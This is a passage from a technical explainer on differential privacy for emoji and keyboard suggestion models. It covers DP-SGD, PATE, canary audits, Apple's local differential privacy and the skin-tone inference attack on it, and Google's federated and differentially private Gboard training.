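A value of ε means little without the unit of privacy, which could be one reaction, one person's data or one organisation's data. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of units grows. If ε = 1 for one reaction, the general guarantee for 20 reactions is ε = 20, which allows their presence or absence to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

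The Juniper message shows why this matters for the message classifier. Colleagues' reactions to it produced twelve message-reaction pairs. If the unit is one pair, a guarantee of ε = 1 weakens to ε = 12 for the whole set, which rules out practically no attack. Making the unit one person doesn't fully solve the problem because, as with minimum-count thresholds, the company has to choose between the author and the people who reacted. If each pair belongs to the person who reacted, the message's text is in twelve people's data, and the guarantee for it still weakens to ε = 12.

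A guarantee for each person also covers only what that person contributed. If somebody else writes "Priya starts medical leave on Monday", Priya's guarantee does not cover that message. Kulynych and colleagues raise a similar problem with text from the internet, where information about one person can appear in many documents, and suggest the document as a more practical unit of protection.

Protecting each organisation's data as a unit would cover all these cases, along with code names and staff morale. It would also need the most noise, because there are fewer organisations than people and each contributes far more data. Ted points out that to protect individuals, a developer has to know which data came from whom. A chat service has this information. Meeting this requirement is easy when a dataset contains identifiers and impossible for text scraped from the open web.

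Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, protects a much smaller unit. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count as separate units. The same document could appear up to seven times in the training data. If it fills one sequence each time, the guarantee for a document that appears seven times weakens to ε = 14.

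### How DP-SGD trains a model

Adding noise to a finished neural network works badly, because nobody can usefully calculate how much one message might have changed its parameters. Abadi and colleagues instead add the noise during training. Their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent or DP-SGD, repeats the following steps thousands of times:

1. **Sample.** The program picks a random group of training examples, giving each one the same small chance q of selection.
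2. **Compute the gradients.** For each example separately, the program works out how to change every parameter to reduce the loss on that example. The resulting list of numbers is the example's gradient.
3. **Clip.** If a gradient is longer than a limit C, the program scales it down to length C.
4. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divides by the expected group size L.
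5. **Update.** The program changes the parameters according to this noisy average.
6. **Track the privacy spent.** A calculation called a privacy accountant keeps a running total, and training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

Steps 3 and 4 can be written as

noisy average = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / L

Clipping matters most for unusual messages. Suppose C is 1. An ordinary "Thanks!" with a heart might have a gradient of length 0.3, which clipping doesn't change. The model gives the duck in the Juniper message a low probability, so that message's gradient might have length 12, and the program divides it by 12. No example can then change the sum by more than 1, and the noise is proportional to that maximum.

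The noise in step 4 doesn't grow with the group, so it has less effect in larger groups. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that the usefulness of DP-SGD for language models depends on very large groups. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps, with groups averaging about 518,000 sequences.

The accounting in step 6 made the method practical. Adding up the privacy loss from every step gives a very large total. Abadi and colleagues devised a more precise calculation that accounts for the shape of the noise and the random sampling. In one of their examples, with q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the best earlier calculation gave ε = 9.34, while theirs gave ε = 1.26 for the same training and noise because they had proved a tighter bound.

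The guarantee also limits memorisation as Feldman measures it. The Juniper message had a score of 0.89 in the earlier example, where 1% of training runs without it produced a model that suggested the duck. With ε = 1 for the whole set of twelve pairs, at most 2.7% of runs with the message can produce such a model, so the score falls to 0.017 or less. The guarantee also removes some useful suggestions. A team that reacts to every Juniper message with a duck won't get the duck as a suggestion until the joke appears in enough separate units of the training data.

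### Why queries no longer matter

An attacker can query a model trained with DP-SGD any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee. Suppose the attacker sends a million sentences and applies some rule to the answers to infer membership. The possible models for which the rule gives "member" form a set S, and the definition already covers every such set. This property, called post-processing, means that the guarantee also covers label-only attacks, boundary attacks and attacks not yet invented. The guarantee also covers an attacker who extracts the keyboard model from a phone and reads all its parameters.

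Post-processing covers only calculations that don't use the private data again. If a service re-ranks a private model's suggestions with the exact emoji counts of a workspace, those counts can still leak. Retraining also uses the data again. If a company trains a new model every month at ε = 1 and keeps the old messages in the training data, the total ε for those messages can reach 12 after a year.

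### Adding noise to the answers instead

A company can also train an ordinary model and add noise to each answer, a method called private prediction. It suits companies that already have a good model and don't want to retrain it. But the model has still memorised private data, so each answer adds to the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1 per answer, the rival's three sentences about Juniper, Willow and Aspen bring the total ε to 0.3, and 1,000 sentences bring it to 100. An emoji service that answers for every message would exceed any reasonable limit on the total almost at once.

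Private prediction can also require a lot of noise because, without more information about the model, the company has to assume that one training message could change the answer completely. Ghitu and Wicker report that private prediction generally performs worse than private training, although they and others are developing methods to calculate how much one record could actually change an answer. Like other defences that change the scores, private prediction can't protect a keyboard model stored on the attacker's phone.

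PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, gets around the limit on queries by using private prediction only during training. For the message classifier, it would work like this:

1. The company divides the private messages into, say, 250 separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each.
2. The company collects messages that aren't private. For each one, every teacher votes for an emoji.
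3. The company adds noise to the vote counts and keeps only the winner.
4. The company trains a "student" model on these messages and their winning emoji, and releases only the student.

Each private message can influence only one teacher, and so only one vote. If "Juniper signs on Friday" is among the messages in step 2, the teacher that memorised the duck votes for it, but 190 others vote for the handshake, so the student learns the handshake. If the company puts all of an organisation's messages in the same part, the guarantee covers the whole organisation.

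Only the votes in step 3 add to the privacy loss. The student can then answer any number of queries without further privacy loss, since its answers are post-processing. The loss from the votes can still be large. When one teacher's vote changes, one count falls by one and another rises by one, so the sensitivity is 2. Laplace noise with a scale of 20 then gives ε = 0.1 per vote, and 1,000 votes give ε = 100 by simple addition. PATE therefore needs careful accounting, few votes and strong agreement between the teachers. It also needs non-private messages that resemble workplace chat, which may be hard to find.

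### What privacy costs in accuracy

Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD, found that it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 80% without differential privacy to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. Results for text have improved since then, mainly because developers now start from a language model trained on public text and use private data only to adapt it.

Sha and colleagues adapted RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, to four tasks, using only 1,024 private examples for each. Their method trains only the layers that tolerate noise best, and they tried it with and without another technique that reduces the number of trained parameters. The table shows the better result in each case.

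| Task | Possible answers | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 2 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 2 | 78.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 3 | 77.0% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5) | 5 | 48.3% | 51.4% | 51.6% |

For simple sentiment, strong privacy barely reduced performance compared with weak privacy. On the two tasks with more than two possible answers, performance fell by three to five percentage points.

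Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared differentially private training with ordinary training in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. They used the smaller RoBERTa-base on the same film reviews, at ε = 4. Their method lets the parameters change in only a few directions, so the noise affects fewer numbers.

| Training | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.1% |
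| DP-SGD on all parameters | 75.9% |
| DP-SGD on small added modules | 89.1% |
| Few directions, learned from another set of reviews treated as public | 90.1% |
| Few directions, learned privately | 78.9% |

Zheng and colleagues' headline figure is 93.2%, but it appears to rely on directions learned from the private data without noise, which the privacy guarantee would not cover. The 90.1% figure is fairer, and it implies that privacy lowers performance by about five points.

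DP-SGD on all parameters scored 75.9% here, while Sha and colleagues got 93.0% from the same basic method at ε = 1, with a larger model and different settings. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that DP-SGD is highly sensitive to settings such as the clipping limit and the size of the groups. A new method can therefore look impressive when it is compared with badly tuned DP-SGD. Tuning on private data also weakens the privacy guarantee, because every trial run uses the data. *PLRV-O* (2025), which draws its noise from a different distribution than usual, reports sentence classification close to non-private accuracy at ε of 3 or less.

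None of these tasks has more than five possible answers, while an emoji model has at least 100. The nearest comparison is in *Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026), which tests a private classifier on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types. At ε = 2, the classifier was right 27% of the time on BANKING77, compared with 86% on AG News, which has only four types of news story. The classifier is deliberately simple, which explains some of the low score. But with less noise, and so a weaker privacy guarantee, it reached 64% on BANKING77, so at least 36 points of the loss came from the noise. When there are many possible answers, each has fewer examples to outweigh the noise. A private emoji model would probably predict hearts and thumbs-up well but fail to learn many of the rare emoji.

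Training with differential privacy can also worsen suggestions more for some people than for others. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* lists amplifying existing biases among the drawbacks of DP-SGD. People who write in a language few other customers use would probably get worse suggestions, although they may be among those who most need the protection.

Training a whole language model privately reduces its performance much more than privately adapting an existing one. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. Its developers compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. An emoji model doesn't need general knowledge, so the results for classifiers are a better guide.

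### Private training on patients' records

The best evidence on how private training affects the most exposed people comes from Knolle and colleagues. They trained 200 models at each of several values of ε, using electrocardiograms and mammograms. As ε fell, the attack became less successful against individual patients, including the most exposed ones.

Knolle and colleagues' guarantee covered single records, although many patients had several. The mammogram collection has about 19 images per patient on average. The definition of differential privacy limits an attack's AUC for one record to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 0.73 at ε = 1, and Knolle and colleagues calculated a tighter limit for their training method. The attack mostly stayed within this single-record limit even though patients had several records, but at ε = 1 its AUC exceeded the limit for some patients.

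The proof never covered a patient's records together, so this result doesn't contradict it. Knolle and colleagues expected the result and recommend making the patient the unit of privacy. Chance may also have contributed, since patients with more records tend to have higher maximum scores. In a chat service, where one person may write thousands of messages, a guarantee for single messages would leave a much larger gap in that person's protection.

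### What the guarantee means for attribute inference

Differential privacy also limits attribute inference, but the limit depends on how well the attacker could guess anyway. Kulynych and colleagues prove one formula that covers attribute inference, reconstructing a record and singling a person out. In its simplest form,

success ≤ e^ε × baseline + δ

Here the baseline is the attacker's best chance of guessing correctly without the model. The second limit on membership inference applies in the same way.

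Dana's colleague had twelve possible cities. If all are equally likely, the baseline chance of guessing the right one is 1/12, or 8.3%. At ε = 1, no attack on the model can raise that chance above 23%. At ε = 4, the two limits together allow it to reach 98%.

That second figure is too pessimistic, because a single pair of ε and δ describes a training method only roughly. Kulynych and colleagues work from the full curve of the best true positive rate at every false positive rate. For a single release with normally distributed noise, Margaryan and Gupta give the result as

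success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + Δ/σ)

where σ is here the standard deviation of the noise itself. If σ equals the sensitivity Δ, then ε is about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The simple limits allow Dana's colleague a success rate of 99%, but this formula allows only 35%.

A better calculation of how much noise is needed lets a company use less of it for the same protection. Kulynych and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier so that no attacker's chance of reconstructing a record could rise by more than 15 percentage points. The classifier was right 52% of the time when they set the noise with an older calculation, and 70% of the time when they used their own.

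They also examined the 2020 US census, whose state-level data has ε = 10.6. An older analysis put an attacker's largest possible gain at more than 99 percentage points, and theirs puts it at 52. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the gain is below 0.001 points. They warn that an organisation could make the risk look small by choosing an unrealistically low baseline. A colleague who already suspects that Dana is moving to Lisbon has a much higher baseline than one in twelve.

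Margaryan and Gupta's weaker guarantee is meant for this kind of attack. It hides only whether a record was replaced by a similar one, so an attacker can learn roughly what a message was about but not its details. This needs less noise. It might hide which city Dana named, since the twelve versions of the sentence are similar. But it doesn't hide the label, which for an emoji model is the reaction, and it isn't designed to hide whether Dana wrote anything.

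The guarantee does not cover facts about the population, as in the smoking example. The formula assumes an attacker who already knows every other record, and therefore these facts. A real attacker may not know them and can learn them from a model trained with differential privacy. That is why the attack on the internals of the hospital model still worked at ε = 1, while the attack on planted passwords in the Smart Reply experiment recovered nothing.

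The unit of privacy determines what counts as a fact about the population. If the unit is one message, a code name that appears in 500 messages from one company counts as a general pattern, and the model may learn it. If the unit is an organisation, the same code name counts as private information from a single contributor.

### Checking the guarantee with canaries

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee holds only if the program does what the proof assumes, and small mistakes can invalidate it. Ordinary training programs often clip the average gradient of a batch to keep training stable. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before averaging, because clipping the average doesn't properly limit one example's contribution. If a programmer uses the ordinary clipping function by mistake, the model still trains normally, but the privacy guarantee isn't valid.

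An audit can catch such errors. The auditor plants canaries, such as invented sentences with unlikely emoji, and includes a random half of them in the training data. The auditor then runs a membership test and measures both error rates. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) gives the inequalities behind the next step, which turns the limit on attackers around:

ε ≥ log((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

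Suppose a company claims ε = 1, and an auditor's test flags 100 of 1,000 member canaries and 10 of 1,000 non-member canaries. The rates are 10% and 1%, so ε appears to be at least log 10, or 2.3. Because the sample is small, the auditor should use the low end of the plausible range for the first rate (8.2%) and the high end for the second (1.8%). If the canaries behave independently, ε is at least 1.5 with 95% confidence. This contradicts the company's claim, though the audit doesn't identify the cause.

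An audit can't prove a model private, because a better attack might reveal more leakage. The number of canaries also limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, even a perfect attack would show only that ε is at least 5.6 at the same confidence. Auditors therefore try to make the test as demanding as possible. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) mentions records crafted for this purpose. Kulynych and colleagues report that attacks by the strongest kind of attacker can come close to the calculated limits, so the calculations aren't overly cautious for such attackers, at least.

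*VaultGemma* reports a weaker check, in which the developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and looked for exact or nearly exact continuations. They found none, while all the earlier, non-private Gemma models had reproduced some. The result is good evidence against verbatim extraction, but the check doesn't measure membership inference.

The canaries also have to match the unit of privacy. A chat company can audit a guarantee for single messages by planting single messages. To audit a guarantee for people, it has to invent employees, each with a history of messages and reactions in the same style. To audit a guarantee for organisations, it would have to invent whole workspaces, and it would need hundreds of them to detect a moderate leak.

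## Adding noise on the phone and training without collecting messages

Training with differential privacy as described above requires a company to hold the messages or reactions. Apple and Google make phone keyboards, which people use to type messages in every app, and both wanted to improve emoji suggestions without collecting that text. Apple's devices add noise to a report about which emoji someone used before sending it, an approach called local differential privacy. Google used federated learning, in which phones do part of the training and send back changes to the model.

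### Randomised response

Local differential privacy grew out of randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s that lets people answer embarrassing questions without giving themselves away. Suppose a company wants to know how many people used the duck emoji today. Each phone gives the true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer with a probability of 25%. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a phone that used the duck as from one that didn't, so ε is log 3, or about 1.1. For any other ε, the phone tells the truth with probability

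e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The company can correct for the false answers because it knows how common they are:

share who used the duck = (share of "yes" answers − 0.25) / 0.5

If 2,900 of 10,000 phones send a "yes", the estimate is 8%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Only about a fifth of the phones that sent a "yes" really used the duck, so a "yes" is weak evidence about any one person. With 100 phones, the standard error would be about 9 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

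### How Apple counts emoji

Asking this question about every emoji would take 2,600 answers per report. Apple's Differential Privacy Team (2017), in *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, describes a shorter method called Count Mean Sketch:

1. The phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. Each is a fixed rule that assigns every emoji a position from 1 to 1,024.
2. The phone writes a row of 1,024 bits, with a 1 at the position of the emoji the person used and a 0 everywhere else.
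3. The phone flips each bit with probability 1 / (1 + e^(ε/2)). Apple set ε to 4 for each emoji report, which makes this probability about 12%.
4. The phone sends the row and the number of the hash function.

If the emoji was a duck, its 1 stays unchanged 88% of the time, but about 122 of the other bits also turn into 1s. Each position stands for two or three emoji, so the 1s in a typical report correspond to roughly 310 emoji.

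The formula uses ε/2 because the rows for two different emoji differ in at most two positions. Each position can change the probability of a particular report by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so both together change it by at most e^ε, or 55 at ε = 4. A shorter overview, Apple's *Differential Privacy*, gives the flipping probability as 1 / (1 + e^ε), which is only 1.8% at the same ε. By the same reasoning, that would give a weaker guarantee of ε = 8, so the strength of the privacy guarantee depends on which formula the phones use.

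To estimate how many people used the duck emoji, the server counts the 1s in the duck's position across all reports, subtracts the number expected from random flipping, and scales up the rest. The error formula in the 2017 paper gives a standard error of about 430 for a million reports. That is small for an emoji that 50,000 people used, but 200 users would be too few to distinguish from the noise. A company that held the raw data could publish the same count at ε = 4 with a standard error below 1.

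Adding noise on the phone reduces accuracy most for small groups. In the example workspace, where the party popper leads the thumbs-up by 30 reactions, central noise at ε = 1 almost never reverses their order. Count Mean Sketch at the same ε would reverse it about 30% of the time. Apple has enough users to avoid this problem, since it has deployed its algorithms on hundreds of millions of devices. It collects emoji reports only from people who opt in, takes one a day from each, and keeps them for up to 18 months. It has used the results to improve emoji predictions for keyboards in different languages.

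### Inferring a skin tone from the reports

*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) showed that many such reports from one person can reveal which skin tone that person usually chooses for emoji. The attack uses the reports, not the outputs of a model. Phones send the reports to Apple over an encrypted connection, so the most likely attacker is Apple or somebody with access to its servers.

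The attacker sorts 1,368 emoji into six groups of 228, one for each skin tone, and computes a score for each tone:

score = average over possible habits of the product, over all reports, of Σ P(report | emoji) × P(emoji | tone, habits)

The sum runs over all 2,600 emoji, because any of them could have produced the report. "Habits" means how often the person uses emoji that come in several skin tones, and how consistently they choose their favourite tone. The attacker knows neither, so the calculation averages over all the possibilities. The attacker then guesses the tone with the highest score.

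Knowing which emoji are popular helps the attacker. If a report fits both a thumbs-up in one tone and a rarely used emoji in another, the thumbs-up is the more likely explanation. Apple collects the reports to learn how popular each emoji is, so it would know this. In the experiments, the better-informed attacker estimated popularity from a million noisy reports by other people.

Gadotti and colleagues simulated 150,000 users. The attacker could decline to guess about people whose reports were unclear. The table therefore gives the share of guesses that were correct, averaged over every cut-off from guessing about everyone to guessing about almost nobody. This measure is different from the AUC used for membership inference. Random guessing scores 0.17.

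| Attacker | 7 daily reports | 30 | 90 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know emoji popularity | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Knows emoji popularity | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Sees the real emoji, without noise | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the better-informed attacker had to guess about every user, it was right about 29% of them after a week and 64% after six months. After 90 reports, it made no mistakes about the 5% of users with the highest confidence scores. These scores closely matched how often the guesses were right, so an attacker can tell which people are exposed.

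The simulated users had every mixture of habits in equal proportion, which is unrealistic, so Gadotti and colleagues repeated the attack with emoji from about 18,000 Twitter users. If someone had posted fewer than 180 emoji, they looped that person's sequence. About 72% of the Twitter users used emoji that come in several skin tones less than a fifth of the time, which makes the attack harder, but three quarters of them chose the same tone more than 80% of the time. More than half of the guesses were right even when the attacker guessed about everyone. To be right 95% of the time after 180 reports, the attacker had to guess only about the most exposed 10% of users.

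By the composition rule, 90 reports at ε = 4 add up to ε = 360, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. But the total does not reliably predict how well an attack works in practice. Gadotti and colleagues also used reports of visited websites to infer the political leaning of the news a person preferred. At ε = 0.1 per report, this attack did no better than guessing after 180 reports, even though the total ε of 18 provides almost no formal protection. However, such a small ε would make Apple's popularity estimates much less accurate.

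The attack assumes that somebody can link reports from the same person. Apple says that its reports carry no device identifiers, and that its server immediately discards IP addresses and any association between reports. If so, an attacker has only one report per person. Gadotti and colleagues reply that this requires trusting Apple, which local differential privacy is supposed to make unnecessary. They add that if people do trust Apple to remove identifiers, Apple could mostly do without the noise. Their experiments show that, over several months, users' privacy depends more on Apple deleting the links than on the noise, though they don't show that Apple has linked anyone's reports.

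A phone could instead reuse an earlier noisy answer when the true answer hasn't changed, as in RAPPOR, which Google built for Chrome. Alternatively, an intermediary could shuffle everyone's reports before Apple receives them, but then users would have to trust the intermediary not to cooperate with Apple.

None of this helps someone who can only see the emoji an Apple keyboard suggests. Suggestions based on these counts combine reports from a very large number of people, and anything calculated from the noisy reports keeps their privacy guarantee.

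### Generated emoji

In April 2025, Apple described a similar system for Genmoji, which draws a new emoji from a typed description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple wants to know which descriptions are popular so it can test its models on them. It says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data.

Apple polls randomly chosen devices, again only those of people who have opted in, to check whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. A device may send the true answer, name a different fragment at random, or report no match. Apple set the noise level so that a term becomes visible only when hundreds of people use it. The answers include no IP address or account identifier.

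Like a minimum-count threshold, this may not hide a code name that many employees of one company type. Apple's description omits ε and how often Apple may poll the same device, so outsiders can't calculate how much protection people have over time. Apple planned to use the same approach for several other features, including its image and writing tools.

### Training the emoji model on phones

Google's keyboard model has to learn which emoji goes with which words, so counting emoji isn't enough. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained it in rounds:

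1. The server picks 1,000 phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains the model on the text stored in its keyboard's cache, about 400 sentences on average, going through them once.
3. Each phone sends back the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The sentences stay on the phone.
4. The server averages the results into a new model and starts the next round.

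The federated model needed about 2,000 rounds of training. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on a server, using 370 million snippets of text from people who had agreed to share them. About 11 million of these contained emoji. In tests on phones, the federated model's first suggestion was right 25.6% of the time and the server-trained model's 23.9%. In a live test against a keyboard with no emoji suggestions, the federated model raised the number of people using emoji each day by 11.2%, and the server-trained model by 9.6%.

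Keeping the text on phones therefore didn't make the suggestions worse. It probably improved them, because the snippets on the server came only from selected apps and were less typical of what people type. The server-trained model was better at deciding when to suggest an emoji, but the researchers could test this only on the server's snippets.

Federated learning doesn't protect against queries to the finished model. Averaging the phones' changes produces a single model that depends on everyone's text, much as it would if Google had collected the text first, so the model could still memorise the Juniper duck. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, acknowledge that federated learning on its own doesn't directly address memorisation. With 1,000 phones in each round, one person's sentence has little influence, but that doesn't guarantee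 privacy. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention differential privacy as a possible addition but don't report using it.

The changes that phones send back can also reveal text to the server. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked federated training of the keyboard's next-word model. They recovered the typed words with high accuracy and could also reconstruct their order. Adding noise on the phone was ineffective against their attacks. Like the skin-tone attack, these attacks require access to what phones send, so a rival who can only type into the keyboard couldn't carry them out.

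Google can prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server read only the sum of many phones' changes. In a simple version, two phones agree on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its change, and the other subtracts it from its own. Each change is unreadable by itself, but the random numbers cancel out in the sum. The finished model is the same as it would be without secure aggregation, so the method doesn't stop queries either.

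### Adding differential privacy to keyboard models

In 2020, Google began limiting the size of each phone's changes and adding noise to a Spanish keyboard model, but it couldn't state a meaningful ε. The usual calculation assumes the server picks phones uniformly at random, but a phone takes part only when it is idle, charging and connected.

McMahan and Thakurta announced a solution in 2022. Their method, DP-FTRL, doesn't need random selection. It limits how often each phone takes part, and the server adds noise that partly cancels out over time. If the noise pushes a parameter up in one round, some of the noise in a later round pushes it back down, so the model ends up closer to where it would have been without noise. The privacy guarantee still holds, and it covers all the data on a device, so a person with one phone gets protection for everything they type on it.

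The table shows the published values of ε, all for δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Year | Keyboard models | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Next-word model for Spanish in Spain | 8.9 |
| 2023 | Seven models that re-rank possible words as someone types | 5.13 to 9.56 |
| 2024 | More than 30 language models | 0.994 to 13.69 |

The 2023 figures come from *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Protection was generally stronger where more people used the keyboard. The Russian model, with an estimated 6.6 million devices available for training, had the lowest ε, and the model for Portugal, with about 0.8 million, had the highest. Two of the next-word models also used secure aggregation, which slowed training noticeably.

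*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) explains how Google got ε below 1. For the Brazilian Portuguese model, more than 12,000 phones took part in each round, and no phone took part in more than two of the 2,000 rounds. A Spanish model for Latin America reached the same ε. For Spain, which has fewer users, a better way of arranging the noise reduced ε from 5.37 to 3.42.

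Under the limits on attackers described earlier, ε = 0.994 strongly protects a single device, while ε = 8.9 formally rules out almost nothing. A sentence that employees type on twelve phones is less protected than one typed on a single phone, as with the twelve Juniper pairs in the message classifier.

Google now requires differential privacy for every new keyboard language model it trains on user data. It doesn't say in its publications on these guarantees whether the emoji model has one.

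### Uploading the text in encrypted form

Google has since changed how it trains some keyboard models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones upload the training text itself. They encrypt it so that only approved programs can read it, inside a protected part of a server's processor called a trusted execution environment:

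1. Google publishes the programs that may process the data in a public log.
2. The phone checks the log, encrypts its data and attaches a policy naming those programs.
3. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to the programs named in the policy.
4. One of these programs trains the model with differential privacy and releases the result.

Google still calls this federated learning, a term it redefined in 2024 based on people's control of their data instead of where the computation happens. But with these models, the text no longer stays on the phone.

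In return, outsiders can check that the published program adds the promised noise, which they couldn't do when an ordinary Google server added it. The guarantee can also be stronger, because the program has all the uploads before it starts and can space out each device's contributions evenly. In one English model, no device took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight times under the old system.

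Daly and colleagues compared a new English model with the one already in use, giving each to 3.5 million devices. People typed equally fast with both and changed the keyboard's suggestions about equally often. The new model's privacy loss, measured by ρ, an alternative to ε, was 0.215 instead of 0.641, about a third as large. The improvement in ε is smaller, from at most about 8.3 to at most about 4.7 by a standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

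The system has trained only models with up to 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security weaknesses. Someone who broke into one could find the text people had typed, whereas under the old system they would have found only changes to a model.

### Stickers in LINE

LINE, a messaging app, combines federated learning with noise added on the phone. LINE's *Improvement to sticker suggestions using privacy preservation technologies* (2023) describes the system, which suggests stickers (large illustrated emoji) to subscribers who can choose from more than 10 million. Working entirely on the phone, the app looks for keywords in what someone types, finds stickers with matching keywords, and ranks them with a model.

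Phones train the ranking model on which of the displayed stickers people chose. Before sending its updated model to LINE, each phone adds noise to it and removes the user's identifier. LINE then averages the updates. Training doesn't use the text of messages, so the ranking model can't memorise "Juniper signs on Friday", though it could in principle reveal something about which stickers people send.

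LINE's announcement doesn't give an ε, so readers can't tell how much the noise hides. It also says that the technology doesn't change the company's existing data policy or immediately improve privacy.

### Who has to be trusted

These systems differ in what users must trust the company with and in whether they limit what someone can learn by querying the finished model.

| System | What leaves the phone | What users have to trust | Limit on what queries reveal |
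|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's emoji counts | One noisy report a day | The phone's software to add the noise, and Apple not to link reports | Yes, from the noise in the reports |
| Google's 2019 emoji model | Changes to the model | Google not to work out text from the changes | None guaranteed |
| Google's language models with differential privacy | Changes to the model | Google not to inspect the changes, and to add the noise correctly | Yes, with a published ε |
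| The same with secure aggregation | Changes that the server can read only as a sum | Google to follow the protocol and add the noise correctly | Yes, with a published ε |
| Google's encrypted uploads | Encrypted text | The protected hardware, and outside experts to check the published programs | Yes, with a limit that outsiders can check |
| LINE's stickers | Noisy changes to the model | The app to add enough noise | Unknown, because the announcement gives no ε |

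A system that hides more from the company doesn't necessarily do more to stop outsiders from inferring private data from the model's outputs. Secure aggregation can hide each phone's changes from Google and still produce a model that has memorised the Juniper duck. A company that reads every message can still use DP-SGD to train a differentially private model.

Unlike a keyboard maker, a workplace chat service such as Slack already processes messages on its servers, so adding noise on employees' phones wouldn't hide anything from it. It would also make a small workspace's emoji counts much less accurate than adding noise on the server with the same ε. It makes more sense to add the noise there, either to the count table or while training the classifier.
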